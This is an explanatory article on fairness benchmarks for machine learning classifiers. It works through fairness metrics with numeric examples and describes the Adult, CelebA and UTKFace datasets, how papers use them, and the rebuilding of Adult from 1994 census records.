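# Fairness benchmarks in machine learning: what the Adult, CelebA and UTKFace datasets can and cannot show

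## How a classifier is scored for fairness

A fairness benchmark is a public dataset that researchers use to test whether a machine learning model treats demographic groups alike. The models are mostly binary classifiers, which give a yes-or-no answer about each person in the data. Adult, CelebA and UTKFace are often used for these tests. Adult contains US census records, and the classifier usually predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. CelebA and UTKFace contain photographs of faces, and the classifier might predict whether the person is smiling or is over a certain age.

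The classifier predicts from features, such as a person's occupation and schooling or the pixels of a photograph. Each record also has a target label, which is the recorded answer the classifier tries to predict, and a sensitive attribute, usually sex, race or age, which defines the groups being compared.

Researchers divide the records into training data and test data. During training, a program adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers agree with the target labels as often as possible. Researchers keep the test data out of training because a model can do well on examples it has already seen by memorising them. Hort, Chen and colleagues (2022) surveyed 341 publications on fairness methods in *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* and found that the most common simple splits were 80% for training and 20% for testing, or 70% and 30%. Accuracy is the share of test records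 on which the model's answer matches the target label, so errors in the labels make the score wrong too.

### Three gaps, worked through on 2,000 people

Suppose a classifier produces these results on test data with two groups of equal size.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Positive target label | 300 | 100 |
| Positives found | 240 | 60 |
| False positives | 70 | 45 |
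| Base rate | 30% | 10% |
| Share receiving a positive prediction | 31% | 10.5% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 5% |
| Accuracy | 87% | 91.5% |

The base rate is the share of a group whose target label is positive. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of those people to whom the classifier says yes. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of people with a negative label to whom it says yes anyway. With Ŷ = 1 for a positive prediction, the three common measures are:

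- Demographic parity gap = |P(Ŷ = 1 in A) − P(Ŷ = 1 in B)| = 31 − 10.5 = 20.5 points
- Equal opportunity gap = |TPR(A) − TPR(B)| = 80 − 60 = 20 points
- Equalized odds gap = the larger of |TPR(A) − TPR(B)| and |FPR(A) − FPR(B)| = the larger of 20 and 5 = 20 points

Demographic parity compares only the rate of positive predictions across groups. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced two criteria that also use the target label, equal opportunity and equalized odds. In the paper's loan example, equal opportunity requires that people who would repay have the same chance of getting a loan, whatever their group. Equalized odds adds the same requirement for people who would default.

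All three gaps are large here, and group B has the lower rate in each case. Yet the classifier is more accurate on group B, because it correctly rejects 855 of the group's 900 people with a negative label, and these more than offset the 40 positives it misses. Comparing accuracy between groups would therefore mislead anyone worried about qualified people in group B.

Papers differ in how they combine the two parts of equalized odds into one number. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, take the larger difference, as above. Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues (2026), in *FairSplit*, add the two differences, and the benchmark in *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness* (2025) averages them, a measure usually called average odds. For the classifier in the table, these formulas give 20, 25 and 12.5 points, so a reader comparing equalized odds figures across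 papers has to check the formula first. Hort and colleagues print a version of average odds that keeps the plus and minus signs, so differences in opposite directions can cancel out. If group B's false positive rate were 30% instead of 5%, the two differences would be +20 and −20, and their signed average would be zero.

The p-rule is a variant of demographic parity that divides the smaller share of positive predictions by the larger, instead of subtracting one from the other. Here it is 10.5/31, or about 34%. A related "80% rule", whose formula appears in *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025), requires a ratio of at least 0.8. Ratios and differences can leave quite different impressions. If a classifier gives positive predictions to 2% of one group and 1% of the other, the gap is one percentage point and the p-rule is 50%.

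Among the publications that Hort and colleagues surveyed, 136 used the difference in positive predictions, about 90 used equal opportunity, 60 used a ratio and about 50 used equalized odds. They counted 109 distinct metrics, and 45% of the publications with experiments reported only one. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) still treats the main three as the standard measures for binary classifiers.

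### Why base rates matter

A classifier that answers "no" to everyone has a positive prediction rate, true positive rate and false positive rate of 0% for both groups, so every gap is zero. Its accuracy is still 80%, since 1,600 of the 2,000 people have a negative label. Hardt and colleagues note that any constant answer satisfies equalized odds trivially. A gap reported without an accuracy figure is therefore close to meaningless, and even with one it can mislead. In the version of Adult that Shkabrii and colleagues use, 75.2% of people have a negative label, so a program can reach 75.2% accuracy without learning anything, by always answering "no".

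A perfect classifier, by contrast, selects exactly the 300 positives in group A and the 100 in group B. Its equal opportunity and equalized odds gaps are zero, but its demographic parity gap is 20 points, the difference between the base rates. One of Hardt and colleagues' main objections to demographic parity is that it rules out a perfect classifier when base rates differ. Whether that objection succeeds depends on how far one trusts the target labels. Someone who thinks the labels record past discrimination may not want a classifier that reproduces them perfectly.

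The arithmetic behind this is short. In any group,

share of positive predictions = TPR × base rate + FPR × (1 − base rate).

Group A's share of positive predictions is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.31. The demographic parity gap therefore depends on the groups' base rates as well as the classifier's error rates. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) notes that if base rates change while error rates stay the same, demographic parity can change even though equalized odds stays fixed. Suppose group B's base rate rose from 10% to 30% and nothing else changed. Its share of positive predictions would rise from 10.5% to 21.5%, and the demographic parity gap would fall from 20.5 points to 9.5, though the classifier had not improved. The other two gaps would stay at 20 points.

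Demographic parity also forces a classifier to make errors when base rates differ between groups. Suppose two groups have 1,000 people each, with 30% positive in group A and 10% in group B. A classifier that labels 20% of each group positive must miss at least 100 positives in group A and wrongly accept at least 100 people in group B. Han Zhao and Geoffrey Gordon proved that, in general, the two groups' error rates must sum to at least the base-rate gap minus the demographic parity gap. Shkabrii and colleagues apply this bound to the benchmark datasets. With sex as the sensitive attribute, they report base-rate gaps of 19.8 percentage points for income on Adult and 40.0 points for the label "Attractive" on CelebA.

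On CelebA, their baseline model (the same classifier trained without any fairness method) had a demographic parity gap of 52.8 points. It exaggerated a difference that was already in the labels. The bound imposes no cost on trimming that excess, and one of the methods they tested did trim it, to 45.9 points, with no loss in predictive quality. Below 40 points some error is unavoidable. When they varied only the base-rate gap, from 5 points to 45, the loss in average precision from using their own method, FairSplit, grew from 0.9 points to 6.7. (Average precision measures how well a model ranks people with positive labels above the rest.)

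Closing one gap can also open another. Suppose the classifier that selects 20% of each group makes as few mistakes as possible. It finds 200 of the 300 positives in group A and all 100 in group B, so the demographic parity gap is zero but the equal opportunity gap is 33 points, this time against group A. Something similar happened when Shkabrii and colleagues tuned eight fairness methods on Adult for the smallest demographic parity gap. All eight reduced it from 19.4 points to about 6 or less. Seven of them also more than doubled the equal opportunity gap, from 9.3 points to between 21.8 and 34.2, which a paper reporting only demographic parity would not have shown. The eighth, FairSplit, reduced the equal opportunity gap to 8.2 points.

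### Fairness methods and the accuracy-fairness curve

Researchers sort fairness methods by the stage at which they intervene. Pre-processing methods change the training data, for example by giving extra weight to people whose combination of group and label is rarer than it would be if the two were unrelated. In-processing methods change the training itself, typically by adding a penalty that grows with the gap, so that training has to limit both errors and the gap. Post-processing methods keep the trained model as it is and change how its scores become answers. Most classifiers produce a score between 0 and 1 and output yes above some threshold, often 0.5, and post-processing sets a separate threshold for each group. Hort and colleagues found 212 publications with in-processing methods, 123 with pre-processing and 56 with post-processing. Some of these publications combined several types.

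Post-processing is the easiest method to follow in the worked example. Suppose that with a lower threshold for group B, the classifier finds 80 of the group's 100 positives, but false positives rise from 45 to 90. Group B now has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 10%, the same as group A. The classifiers so far compare as follows, with both groups combined:

| Classifier | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap | Equal opportunity gap | Equalized odds gap |
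|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 89.25% | 20.5 | 20 | 20 |
| Lower threshold in group B | 88% | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| "No" to everyone | 80% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Perfect | 100% | 20 | 0 | 0 |

Equalizing the error rates cost 1.25 points of accuracy and left a demographic parity gap of 14 points, because the base rates still differ.

Most methods have a setting of this sort, either a penalty weight or a permitted gap. Varying it produces a series of classifiers, and plotting the accuracy of each against its gap gives the accuracy-fairness curve. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (Sakata and Fukuchi, 2026) draws such curves for Adult, CelebA and UTKFace with accuracy on the horizontal axis and the demographic parity gap on the vertical, so better classifiers are closer to the bottom right. One classifier dominates another if it is at least as good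 on both axes and strictly better on one. The lower-threshold classifier in the table would dominate one with 87% accuracy and a 15-point gap, so nobody who cared only about accuracy and the gap would choose the latter. The achievable classifiers that no other achievable classifier dominates form the Pareto front. Choosing among them is a value judgement about how much accuracy to give up for a smaller gap.

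An in-processing method usually has to be retrained for every point on the curve, whereas post-processing needs only new thresholds. Sakata and Fukuchi add that post-processing often loses more accuracy for the same gap. How far that holds is a contested empirical question.

The curves of two methods often cross, and their ranking then depends on how the curves are summarised. Shkabrii and colleagues discard every setting that falls below 95% of the baseline model's average precision on held-out data, then report the remaining setting with the smallest demographic parity gap. Sakata and Fukuchi instead measure two areas on the plot. The first, measured from the worst corner, grows as a method's best points improve. The second, measured from the best corner, grows as its worst points get worse. On UTKFace, a rival method called FairBiNN beats theirs on the first area (0.888 against 0.858,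 where higher is better) but does much worse on the second (0.258 against 0.101, where lower is better).

### What a score might be evidence for

A good result on one of these datasets could support any of three claims: that a method reduces a gap on this data, that it beats other methods, or that it would make a real decision fairer. Each claim needs different evidence, but researchers easily shift from one to another in their papers.

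To show that a method reduces a gap on a dataset such as Adult, a researcher needs to test the baseline and treated models on the same data, give the formula for the gap, and report an accuracy figure that rules out a model that predicts "no" for everyone. The researcher also needs more than one training run, since the gap and the accuracy vary between runs. A benchmark is well suited to testing this modest claim.

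Showing that one fairness method is better than others requires testing them under the same conditions, which is harder than it sounds. Han, Chi and colleagues (2023) found in *FFB* that the accuracies earlier papers reported on Adult differed by as much as 17 points, which they attribute to inconsistent data preparation and splits. Cruz and Hardt point to two further errors. A method may start from a stronger underlying model than the others, so that its advantage comes from the model rather than from how it handles fairness. It may also keep more accuracy because it reduces the gap between groups only to 5 points, while the method it is compared with reduces the gap to zero.

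Every gap in this section is calculated from three columns of data (the prediction, the target label and the group), so it cannot show whether a real decision would become fairer. Hardt and colleagues proved that situations with different causes, which people might judge quite differently, can look identical in those columns. For example, the table would be the same whether group B's base rate of 10% reflected a real difference in the outcome or the judgment of whoever filled in the labels. Shkabrii and colleagues acknowledge that a model which perfectly reproduces historically biased labels "may be accurate yet unfair", and Hort and colleagues warn that results on public datasets might not carry over to real applications. Cruz and Hardt, who trained and tested 11,000 models, say that their work does not help decide whether error rates should be equalized.

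## What is in Adult, CelebA and UTKFace, and how papers use them

Adult was created to test how accurate classifiers are. CelebA came out of work on recognising facial features, and UTKFace out of work on simulating ageing. Fairness researchers started using the datasets later because each one records both something to predict and the groups to compare.

| | Adult | CelebA | UTKFace |
|---|---|---|---|
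| Released | 1996 | 2015 | 2017 |
| Original purpose | Testing classifiers | Recognising facial attributes | Simulating ageing |
| Size | 48,842 people | 202,599 photographs of 10,177 people | About 23,700 photographs |
| Contents | 14 features and an income label | 40 true/false attributes | Age, gender and race |
| Source of the labels | Answers to a survey | A labelling company | An algorithm, with a human check |
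| Licence | Any use, with credit | Non-commercial research | Non-commercial research |

### Adult

Barry Becker and Ronny Kohavi of the computer maker Silicon Graphics extracted Adult from 1994 US census data and donated it to a public archive in April 1996. Becker kept only people over 16 who had some income and some working hours. The archive's entry, UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Adult* (1996), lists 14 features: age, type of employer, education (once as a category and once as a number), marital status, occupation, family relationship, race, sex, capital gains, capital losses, weekly working hours, native country and a variable called fnlwgt. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022), a survey of the data that fairness researchers use, calls the precise meaning of fnlwgt unclear. University of Toronto's *The Adult dataset*, a copy of the notes that came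 with the data, cites a past use in a 1996 paper by Kohavi about making a simple kind of classifier more accurate.

Adult has two values for sex and five for race: White, Black, Asian-Pacific Islander, American Indian-Eskimo and Other. About two thirds of the people are men and about 85% are white, so comparisons between the smaller racial groups use only a small part of the dataset.

Of the three datasets, Adult has the best record on consent. According to Fabris and colleagues, trained and paid interviewers collected the answers, and the respondents agreed to give them. But they agreed to a government survey, and are very unlikely to have expected machine learning papers to use their answers for the next thirty years. The archive's licence (CC BY 4.0) lets anyone share and adapt the data for any purpose, including commercial ones, as long as they give credit.

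Kohavi and Becker randomly split the records into 32,561 for training and 16,281 for testing, according to the original notes copied in *uci census codebook*. The notes also record that 3,620 people, or 7%, have at least one missing value. Many researchers drop these people, which changes the task slightly. The share earning more than $50,000 rises from 23.93% to 24.78%, because only about 13% of the people dropped were high earners.

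### CelebA

Liu, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild*, wanted a system that could recognise attributes such as glasses or a smile in photographs taken in everyday conditions. They needed far more labelled faces than anyone had, so they selected photographs from CelebFaces, an existing collection of celebrity faces, and had a professional company label each one with 40 attributes and the positions of five points on the face. This produced more than eight million attribute labels.

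Some CelebA attributes, such as "Eyeglasses" and "Wearing Hat", describe things anyone can see, while others, such as "Attractive", "Big Nose" and "Oval Face", are matters of opinion. "Male" and "Young" are the two that fairness researchers can most easily use as sensitive attributes. About 58% of the photographs show women, according to the "Male" label. CelebA has no attribute for race, so *Fairness GAN* (2018) added skin tone by rating one photograph of each of the 10,177 celebrities by hand on a six-point scale of skin types, copying the rating to that person's other photographs, and dividing the scale in the middle to make two groups.

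Users know little about how the company did the labelling. *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (2022) notes that the dataset's creators described it in a single sentence. *Fairness GAN* quotes a fuller account from another paper, which says the labellers were 50 paid men and women aged 20 to 30, recruited in mainland China over three months. Who the labellers were matters for a label like "Attractive", which *Fairness GAN* takes to be the labeller's own judgement of the celebrity. On that reading, the 40-point base-rate gap on that label is a difference in how often these young adults found male and female celebrities attractive.

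CelebA has about 20 photographs of each person. If researchers assigned photographs at random, with 80% for training, nearly everyone in the test data would also appear in the training data, and a model could score well partly by recognizing faces from the training data. Liu and colleagues avoided this by putting all of a person's photographs in the same part of the data. The first part has roughly 8,000 people (160,000 photographs), and the other two have about 1,000 people (20,000 photographs) each. Researchers now use the first part for training, the second for validation (choosing settings) and the third for testing. The test photographs therefore show only about 1,000 people. For anything that stays the same across a person's photographs, a gap measured on these 20,000 photographs is less certain than if each one showed a different person.

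CelebA's terms of use, given in MMLAB's *Large-scale CelebFaces Attributes (CelebA) Dataset*, are much stricter than Adult's. MMLAB, the laboratory at the Chinese University of Hong Kong that distributes the data, allows only non-commercial research and forbids users to share copies outside their own site. It took the photographs from the internet, does not own them, and mentions no consent from the people in them. It releases the celebrities' identities, which researchers need to make a different split by person, only on request.

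### UTKFace

UTKFace is the least documented of the three. AICIP, the University of Tennessee group that released it, says it has "over 20,000" photographs; the released set has about 23,700. Each photograph shows a single face, and its labels are in the file name, so a name beginning 25_1_2 marks a 25-year-old Asian woman. Ages run from 0 to 116, gender has two codes, and race has five: White, Black, Asian, Indian and Others. The Others category combines Hispanic, Latino and Middle Eastern people. Roughly 43% of the photographs are labelled White, and men and women are close to equal in number.

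The paper cited on the UTKFace page, *Age Progression/Regression by Conditional Adversarial Autoencoder* (Zhang, Song and Qi, 2017), describes a program that takes a photograph of a face and shows it older or younger. Existing collections had few babies and few very old people, so Zhang, Song and Qi searched Bing and Google for terms such as "baby" and "15 years old" and downloaded 7,670 images. They added about 3,000 from two existing face datasets, for a total of 10,670 images spread evenly over age and gender. An even spread suits a program that has to draw every age, but a sample of a real population would not be spread this way.

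That account covers fewer than half as many photographs as AICIP released, and it describes labels for age and gender but not race. The only source for the race labels is the web page. According to one sentence there, the DEX algorithm estimated age, gender and race, and a human annotator checked the results. The sensitive attribute is therefore an algorithm's guess from a person's appearance, checked by someone who probably did not know the person.

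AICIP permits only non-commercial research. It says that the photographs belong to their original owners and that it will remove a picture if the owner asks. This opt-out helps only people who know that their photograph is in the dataset.

### How often researchers use them

Fabris and colleagues made the most systematic count of the datasets used in fairness research. They took every article from 2014 to June 2021 from seven conferences on machine learning, computer vision and algorithmic fairness, and from a range of specialist workshops. They kept those with a string such as "fair", "bias", "discriminat" or "parit" in the title, then removed by hand any that used the word in another sense. The remaining 558 articles used 226 datasets.

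Nepomuceno and Petrillo (2025) reviewed a narrower field in *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness*. They searched the publication database Scopus for computer science papers containing both "software" and "fairness", most recently in September 2025, and found 1,722. They kept 87 after screening and added eight more by following citations.

| | Fabris and colleagues | Nepomuceno and Petrillo |
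|---|---|---|
| Articles examined | 558 | 95 |
| Adult | 118 | 48 |
| COMPAS (criminal defendants in Florida) | 81 | 30 |
| German Credit (bank loans, 1973–1975) | 35 | 37 |
| Bank Marketing | 19 | 27 |
| CelebA | 16 | Not among the nine listed |
| UTKFace | At most 7 | Not among the nine listed |

Adult is the most used dataset in both counts, appearing in 21% of the articles in the older one and 51% in the newer one. This difference doesn't show growth, because the counts cover different fields. Fabris and colleagues included work on language, search engines and medical images, for which Adult is unsuitable, while the newer count covers software engineering, where researchers mostly test their tools on tabular data. The newer count does show that Adult was still the default dataset in that field in 2025.

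It is less clear how often papers use the face datasets. In the count by Fabris and colleagues, more than ten face datasets appeared at least once, but only CelebA appeared in ten or more articles. UTKFace appeared in at most seven, since that was the number for the tenth most popular dataset of any kind. These figures end in mid-2021, and the 2025 count cannot update them because its search for "software" is a poor way to find computer vision papers.

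Le Quy, Roy and colleagues (2021) started from the datasets in a third survey, *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning*. They searched Google Scholar for "fairness datasets" and related terms and kept public, tabular datasets that at least three fairness papers had used, favouring papers with many citations or in well-ranked venues. The restriction to tables excluded CelebA and UTKFace, and the other criteria favour datasets that are already popular. The survey is a good guide to which datasets are in use, but it doesn't show what proportion of papers use each one. Eight of the 15 entries in its overview come from the United States.

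A few datasets account for much of the work. Of the 226 datasets that Fabris and colleagues counted, more than 100 appeared in only one article each, and only nine appeared in ten or more. Their explanation is mostly historical. Some influential early papers used Adult, COMPAS and German Credit, which gave anyone with a new method a reason to test it on the same data. Using a familiar dataset also shows reviewers that the authors know the field's customs and did not invent data to suit their algorithm. Adult is also easy to download with a few lines of code.

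None of this makes a dataset suitable, as German Credit shows most clearly. Many papers have used it to compare men and women, but Fabris and colleagues point out that it uses the same code for single men as for women who are married, separated or divorced, so a person's sex cannot be recovered. A correction has been available since 2019, yet the dataset still appears in 37 of the 95 papers in the 2025 mapping, although some of those may use age instead of sex. Fabris and colleagues note that Adult, COMPAS and German Credit do contain data from human processes, record sensitive attributes and have base rates that differ between groups. They advise scepticism towards any sweeping claim about the real world based on these datasets.

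### The tasks behind the names

Readers can't tell from a dataset's name what a classifier had to predict. Two papers from 2026 and an older paper define their tasks as follows.

| Dataset | Target label | Groups compared | Paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Income above $50,000 | Men and women | Sakata and Fukuchi; Shkabrii and colleagues |
| CelebA | "Attractive" | Men and women | Sakata and Fukuchi; Shkabrii and colleagues; *Fairness GAN* |
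| CelebA | "Attractive" | Lighter and darker skin | *Fairness GAN* |
| CelebA | "Smiling" | Men and women | Shkabrii and colleagues |
| UTKFace | Age 30 or above | Men and women | Sakata and Fukuchi |

Researchers also use CelebA to predict "Wavy Hair". With UTKFace, some predict three age classes and compare three racial groups, while others predict gender and reduce race to white and non-white.

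Papers use Adult the most consistently, at least in their choice of target and groups. Their use of the face datasets varies much more because those datasets offer more columns to choose from. With "Male" as the sensitive attribute, for example, any of CelebA's 39 other attributes could be the target.

The choice of target attribute affects how hard the task is. When Liu and colleagues tested their own system on CelebA, it was right 92% of the time on "Smiling", 81% on "Attractive", 80% on "Wavy Hair" and 66% on "Oval Face". The gap between "Smiling" and "Wavy Hair" was six times the system's lead over its best rival, which was two points when averaged over all 40 attributes. Models have improved a great deal since 2014, but some of the difference between attributes comes from the labels, since people agree more about whether someone is smiling than about whether their hair is wavy.

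The target also changes what a gap means. Suppose a paper reports a demographic parity gap of 10 points between men and women on CelebA. If the target is "Attractive", which has a base-rate gap of 40 points, the method has removed most of that difference and must have made errors to do so. If the target has a base-rate gap of 10 points, a perfect classifier would produce the same figure without any fairness method.

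Papers that share a task may use different metrics. Sakata and Fukuchi predict "Attractive" and compare men with women, as do Shkabrii and colleagues, but one paper measures predictive quality by accuracy and the other by average precision. Their results cannot be compared without rerunning the experiments. Differences in data preparation, such as whether to drop incomplete rows from Adult, also make results harder to compare.

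### Fewer groups, or a different mix of people

Researchers merge five racial groups into two partly because some fairness methods can handle only two. Shkabrii and colleagues compare their own method with seven earlier ones. Five of these work only with two groups, and the papers that introduced the other two report no tests with more. A researcher who wants to include methods limited to two groups has to merge the groups first.

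Merging racial groups can hide the disparities a fairness test is meant to find. For example, a classifier could have a true positive rate of 80% for white people and rates of 95%, 85%, 75% and 65% for UTKFace's other four racial groups, each with the same number of positives. Those four rates average 80%, so comparing white with non-white people gives an equal opportunity gap of zero. Comparing all five groups gives a gap of 30 points between the highest and lowest rates.

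Using more groups, by contrast, usually makes the reported gap larger. In their mathematical analysis, Shkabrii and colleagues extend the demographic parity gap to several groups by taking the largest difference between any two. Two groups form one pair, three form three pairs and five form ten. The largest of ten differences will usually be bigger than a single difference, particularly when some groups are small and their rates are therefore noisy. Predicting three age classes also changes how accuracy should be read, because random guessing is right a third of the time with three classes of equal size and half the time with two.

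Researchers can also change who is in the data. Some build a skewed training set where, for example, most of the smiling faces belong to women, and then test on a balanced set where smiling is equally common among men and women. This is a sensible way to find out whether a model has learned to use gender as a shortcut, but it produces very different numbers from a test on the original photographs. To see how different, suppose the classifier from the previous section's worked example keeps its true positive rates (80% and 60%) and false positive rates (10% and 5%) on a test set where half of each group is positive.

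| | Original test data | Balanced test data |
|---|---|---|
| Base rates, groups A and B | 30% and 10% | 50% and 50% |
| Accuracy | 89.25% | 81.25% |
| Demographic parity gap | 20.5 points | 12.5 points |
| Equal opportunity gap | 20 points | 20 points |
| Demographic parity gap of a perfect classifier | 20 points | 0 points |

Both columns show the same classifier. A reader who saw only the accuracy and the demographic parity gap might think the right-hand column came from a fairness method that lowered accuracy by eight points to reduce the gap by eight.

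## Rebuilding Adult from census records

By 2021, researchers had used Adult in more than 300 papers on fairness, but its exact source was undocumented. The archive's entry lists the source only as the "1994 Census database", which could describe several US Census Bureau datasets. In *Retiring Adult* (2021), Ding, Hardt and colleagues identified the right one and rebuilt Adult from it. Their version gives each person's income in dollars, whereas Adult records only whether it was above $50,000. They could then change this threshold and see which fairness results changed.

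### Matching the columns

Ronny Kohavi, who donated Adult, also helped create a larger income dataset. Its records came from the 1994 and 1995 Current Population Surveys, according to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Census-Income (KDD)* (2000). The government uses this monthly survey of about 60,000 households to calculate unemployment, and an annual supplement covers income. To rebuild Adult, Ding and colleagues started from the 1994 supplement. Its income figures cover the year before the interview, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Current Population Survey* (1995), so Adult's target label refers to income in 1993.

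The harder job was to work out which of more than 400 survey variables corresponded to Adult's 15 columns (14 features and the income label). Adult's documentation doesn't name the survey variables, so Ding and colleagues repeated the same procedure for each column:

1. Search the survey's variables by keyword for candidates.
2. Use the survey's documentation to translate a candidate's codes into Adult's codes by hand.
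3. For every record in Adult, find the most similar survey record, comparing the candidate and all the columns matched so far.
4. Keep the candidate only if every Adult record has an exact counterpart.

This test becomes stricter with each column. Suppose the researchers have already matched age, sex and working hours, and are now testing a candidate variable for marital status. If Adult contains a divorced woman of 43 who works 38 hours a week, the survey must contain one too. Each added column makes the combinations rarer, so a wrong variable is less likely to fit all 48,842 records by chance.

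Thirteen of the 15 columns matched exactly. The first exception, "native-country", matched for the vast majority of people, and it matched for everyone once Ding and colleagues treated the survey's codes for Russia and Guyana as "unknown". Adult's documentation doesn't list either country, and the researchers don't know why.

The other exception was "fnlwgt", short for final weight. According to the original notes, copied in Hugging Face's *Adult Census Income Dataset*, it is a survey weight. The Census Bureau interviews only a sample, so it weights each respondent by the number of people they represent. It adjusts the weights until the totals agree with separate population estimates for each state, for race by age and sex, and for Hispanic origin by age and sex. Ding and colleagues compared "fnlwgt" with every weight in the survey, found one with a similar distribution but none that matched,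 and left the column out of their experiments.

A survey weight is an odd feature to predict income from because it is not a trait of a person. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository entry for the larger dataset, analysts should use its weight when drawing conclusions about the population, but should not give it to a classifier. Adult's entry has no such warning and lists "fnlwgt" as an ordinary feature, so anyone who trains on all 14 features includes it.

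Becker used the weight as one of his four conditions for choosing records. Ding and colleagues applied the other three (age over 16, income above $100 and at least one hour of work a week) and got 49,531 records, 689 more than Adult has. They think the missing weight condition probably explains the difference.

The match is strong evidence that the reconstruction uses the right survey and that most of Adult's columns mean what the survey's documentation says they mean. It is weaker evidence about the dollar amounts. Adult shows only which side of $50,000 each person was on, so any measure of income that agreed with Adult at that threshold would have produced the same match. The UCI Machine Learning Repository describes Adult's label as based on adjusted gross income, a figure used for tax, while the larger dataset uses total personal income, so the two labels may behave differently. Results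 at other income thresholds still describe real survey respondents, but they may not exactly match what Becker would have got by choosing a different threshold.

### Why accuracy is higher for women and Black people

The $50,000 threshold was high for the time, when median income was $26,000. It was at the 76th percentile of individual income overall, the 88th for Black people and the 89th for women, so few Black people and women have a positive label. *A Burden Shared is a Burden Halved* (2021), a paper on fairness-adjusted classification, counts 1,179 positive labels among the 10,771 women in Adult's training file.

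Ding and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted features to produce a score. It was more accurate for women and Black people than overall. They call this "rather untypical", since models often do worse on historically disadvantaged groups. Comparing the model's accuracy with that of a classifier that answers "no" to everyone shows why this happened.

| | "No" to everyone | Logistic regression | Gain |
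|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 76% | 85% | 9 points |
| Black people | 88% | 91.4% | 3.4 points |
| Women | 89% | 92.7% | 3.7 points |
| Men | 70% | About 81% | About 11 points |

The 70% for men comes from *FairTest* (2015), a paper on a tool for finding biases in data. The 81% can be calculated from the other figures, since women are a third of the records. The model is therefore less accurate for men than for women, but it improves on the trivial answer about three times as much for men.

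Accuracy is an average of two rates, weighted by how common each label is:

accuracy = TPR × base rate + (1 − FPR) × (1 − base rate).

The base rate for women is 11%, so women with a negative label account for 89% of the cases used to calculate accuracy for women. Suppose a classifier had a true positive rate of 60% and a false positive rate of 5% for both sexes. Its accuracy would be 84.5% for men, whose base rate is 30%, and 91.2% for women. The equalized odds gap would be zero, but the accuracies would differ by almost seven points.

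The true positive rates lead to the opposite conclusion, that white people are better served. On the rebuilt data, Ding and colleagues also trained a gradient boosted decision tree, which combines several small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it. It correctly identified 58.0% of the white people who earned more than $50,000 but only 46.5% of the Black people who did.

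### Moving the $50,000 line

With the dollar amounts, Ding and colleagues could create a new prediction task for any income threshold, using the same people and features. They tried thresholds from $6,000 to about $70,000. For each one, they trained a gradient boosted tree as a baseline and measured its accuracy, demographic parity gap and equal opportunity gap. All three varied substantially with the threshold.

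They then applied one pre-processing, one in-processing and one post-processing method, aiming for demographic parity. The pre-processing method, learning fair representations (LFR), replaces each person's features with a new description meant to hide the person's group and keep the other information.

Achieving demographic parity reduced accuracy much more when the income threshold was near $25,000 than when it was near $50,000. The same was true of equal opportunity with the in-processing and post-processing methods. Someone who used only Adult would therefore underestimate how much accuracy is lost by enforcing fairness at a threshold close to the median income.

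Base rates probably explain much of this. Nearly everyone would be above an income threshold of zero and almost nobody above one of a million dollars, so at either extreme the groups would have nearly the same base rate. The difference between them is largest somewhere in the middle, where demographic parity therefore forces the most errors. As the threshold rises, the gap between men and women has probably already begun to shrink by $50,000.

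The income threshold also affected the trade-off between criteria. When the in-processing method enforced demographic parity, the equal opportunity gap grew steadily as the threshold rose. How much this method seems to harm equal opportunity therefore depends partly on a number that Becker and Kohavi picked in the 1990s for a different purpose.

At high income thresholds, so few people had a positive label that the equal opportunity results were too uncertain to compare methods properly. The test set had 13,755 people. If it had the same racial mix as Adult, about 1,320 were Black, and about 160 of them earned more than $50,000. With 160 people, the 95% confidence interval for a true positive rate near 50% is about 8 points either way. If only 4% of the Black people earned more than the threshold, about 53 would remain, and the interval would be 13 points either way. The demographic parity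 gap is less affected because it uses everyone's predictions.

This problem already exists at $50,000 for small groups. Adult's American Indian-Eskimo category has under 1% of the records, or roughly 160 people in the official test set, and most of them earn less than $50,000. An equal opportunity gap for this group would depend on the few who earn more.

Ding and colleagues chose LFR's settings to work well at $50,000 and kept them for every other income threshold, so the settings may explain some of its poorer results elsewhere. This is less of a concern for the other two methods, which ran with default settings. The confidence intervals cover only the uncertainty from the limited number of test records, and would be wider if they included the variation from retraining the model.

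The experiment is still good evidence that the loss in accuracy from making a model fairer, measured at one income threshold, does not apply at another. It doesn't show that the rankings in earlier papers were wrong, since it covers three methods and those papers tested many more.

Adult cannot show which income threshold is the right one. For a loan, the lender's losses from a default would help to set the threshold. But hardly anyone needs to guess from a person's age, job and marital status whether they earn more than $50,000. Fabris and colleagues call the task "contrived" and say its social usefulness is limited. Without a real decision to guide the choice of threshold, there is little reason to trust the result at $50,000 more than the one at $25,000.

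Becker's inclusion rules raise a similar problem. *Smallset Timelines* (2022) removed the income and working-hours requirements from a newer census task that copies these rules, arguing that people who did not work or who lost money are also valid cases for prediction. It then compared the percentages of men and women above the income threshold, and concluded that researchers need to report both the threshold and the inclusion rules.

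### Errors and strengths that come from the survey

Rebuilding Adult cannot correct wrong answers that people gave in 1994. The IPUMS CPS variable *INCTOT* measures total personal income. For surveys of that period, it is the sum of the amounts people reported for 20 types of income, from wages to alimony. Many people don't know these amounts or would rather not share them. When an amount is missing, the Census Bureau fills in an estimate, so some of the incomes behind Adult's labels include amounts the person never reported.

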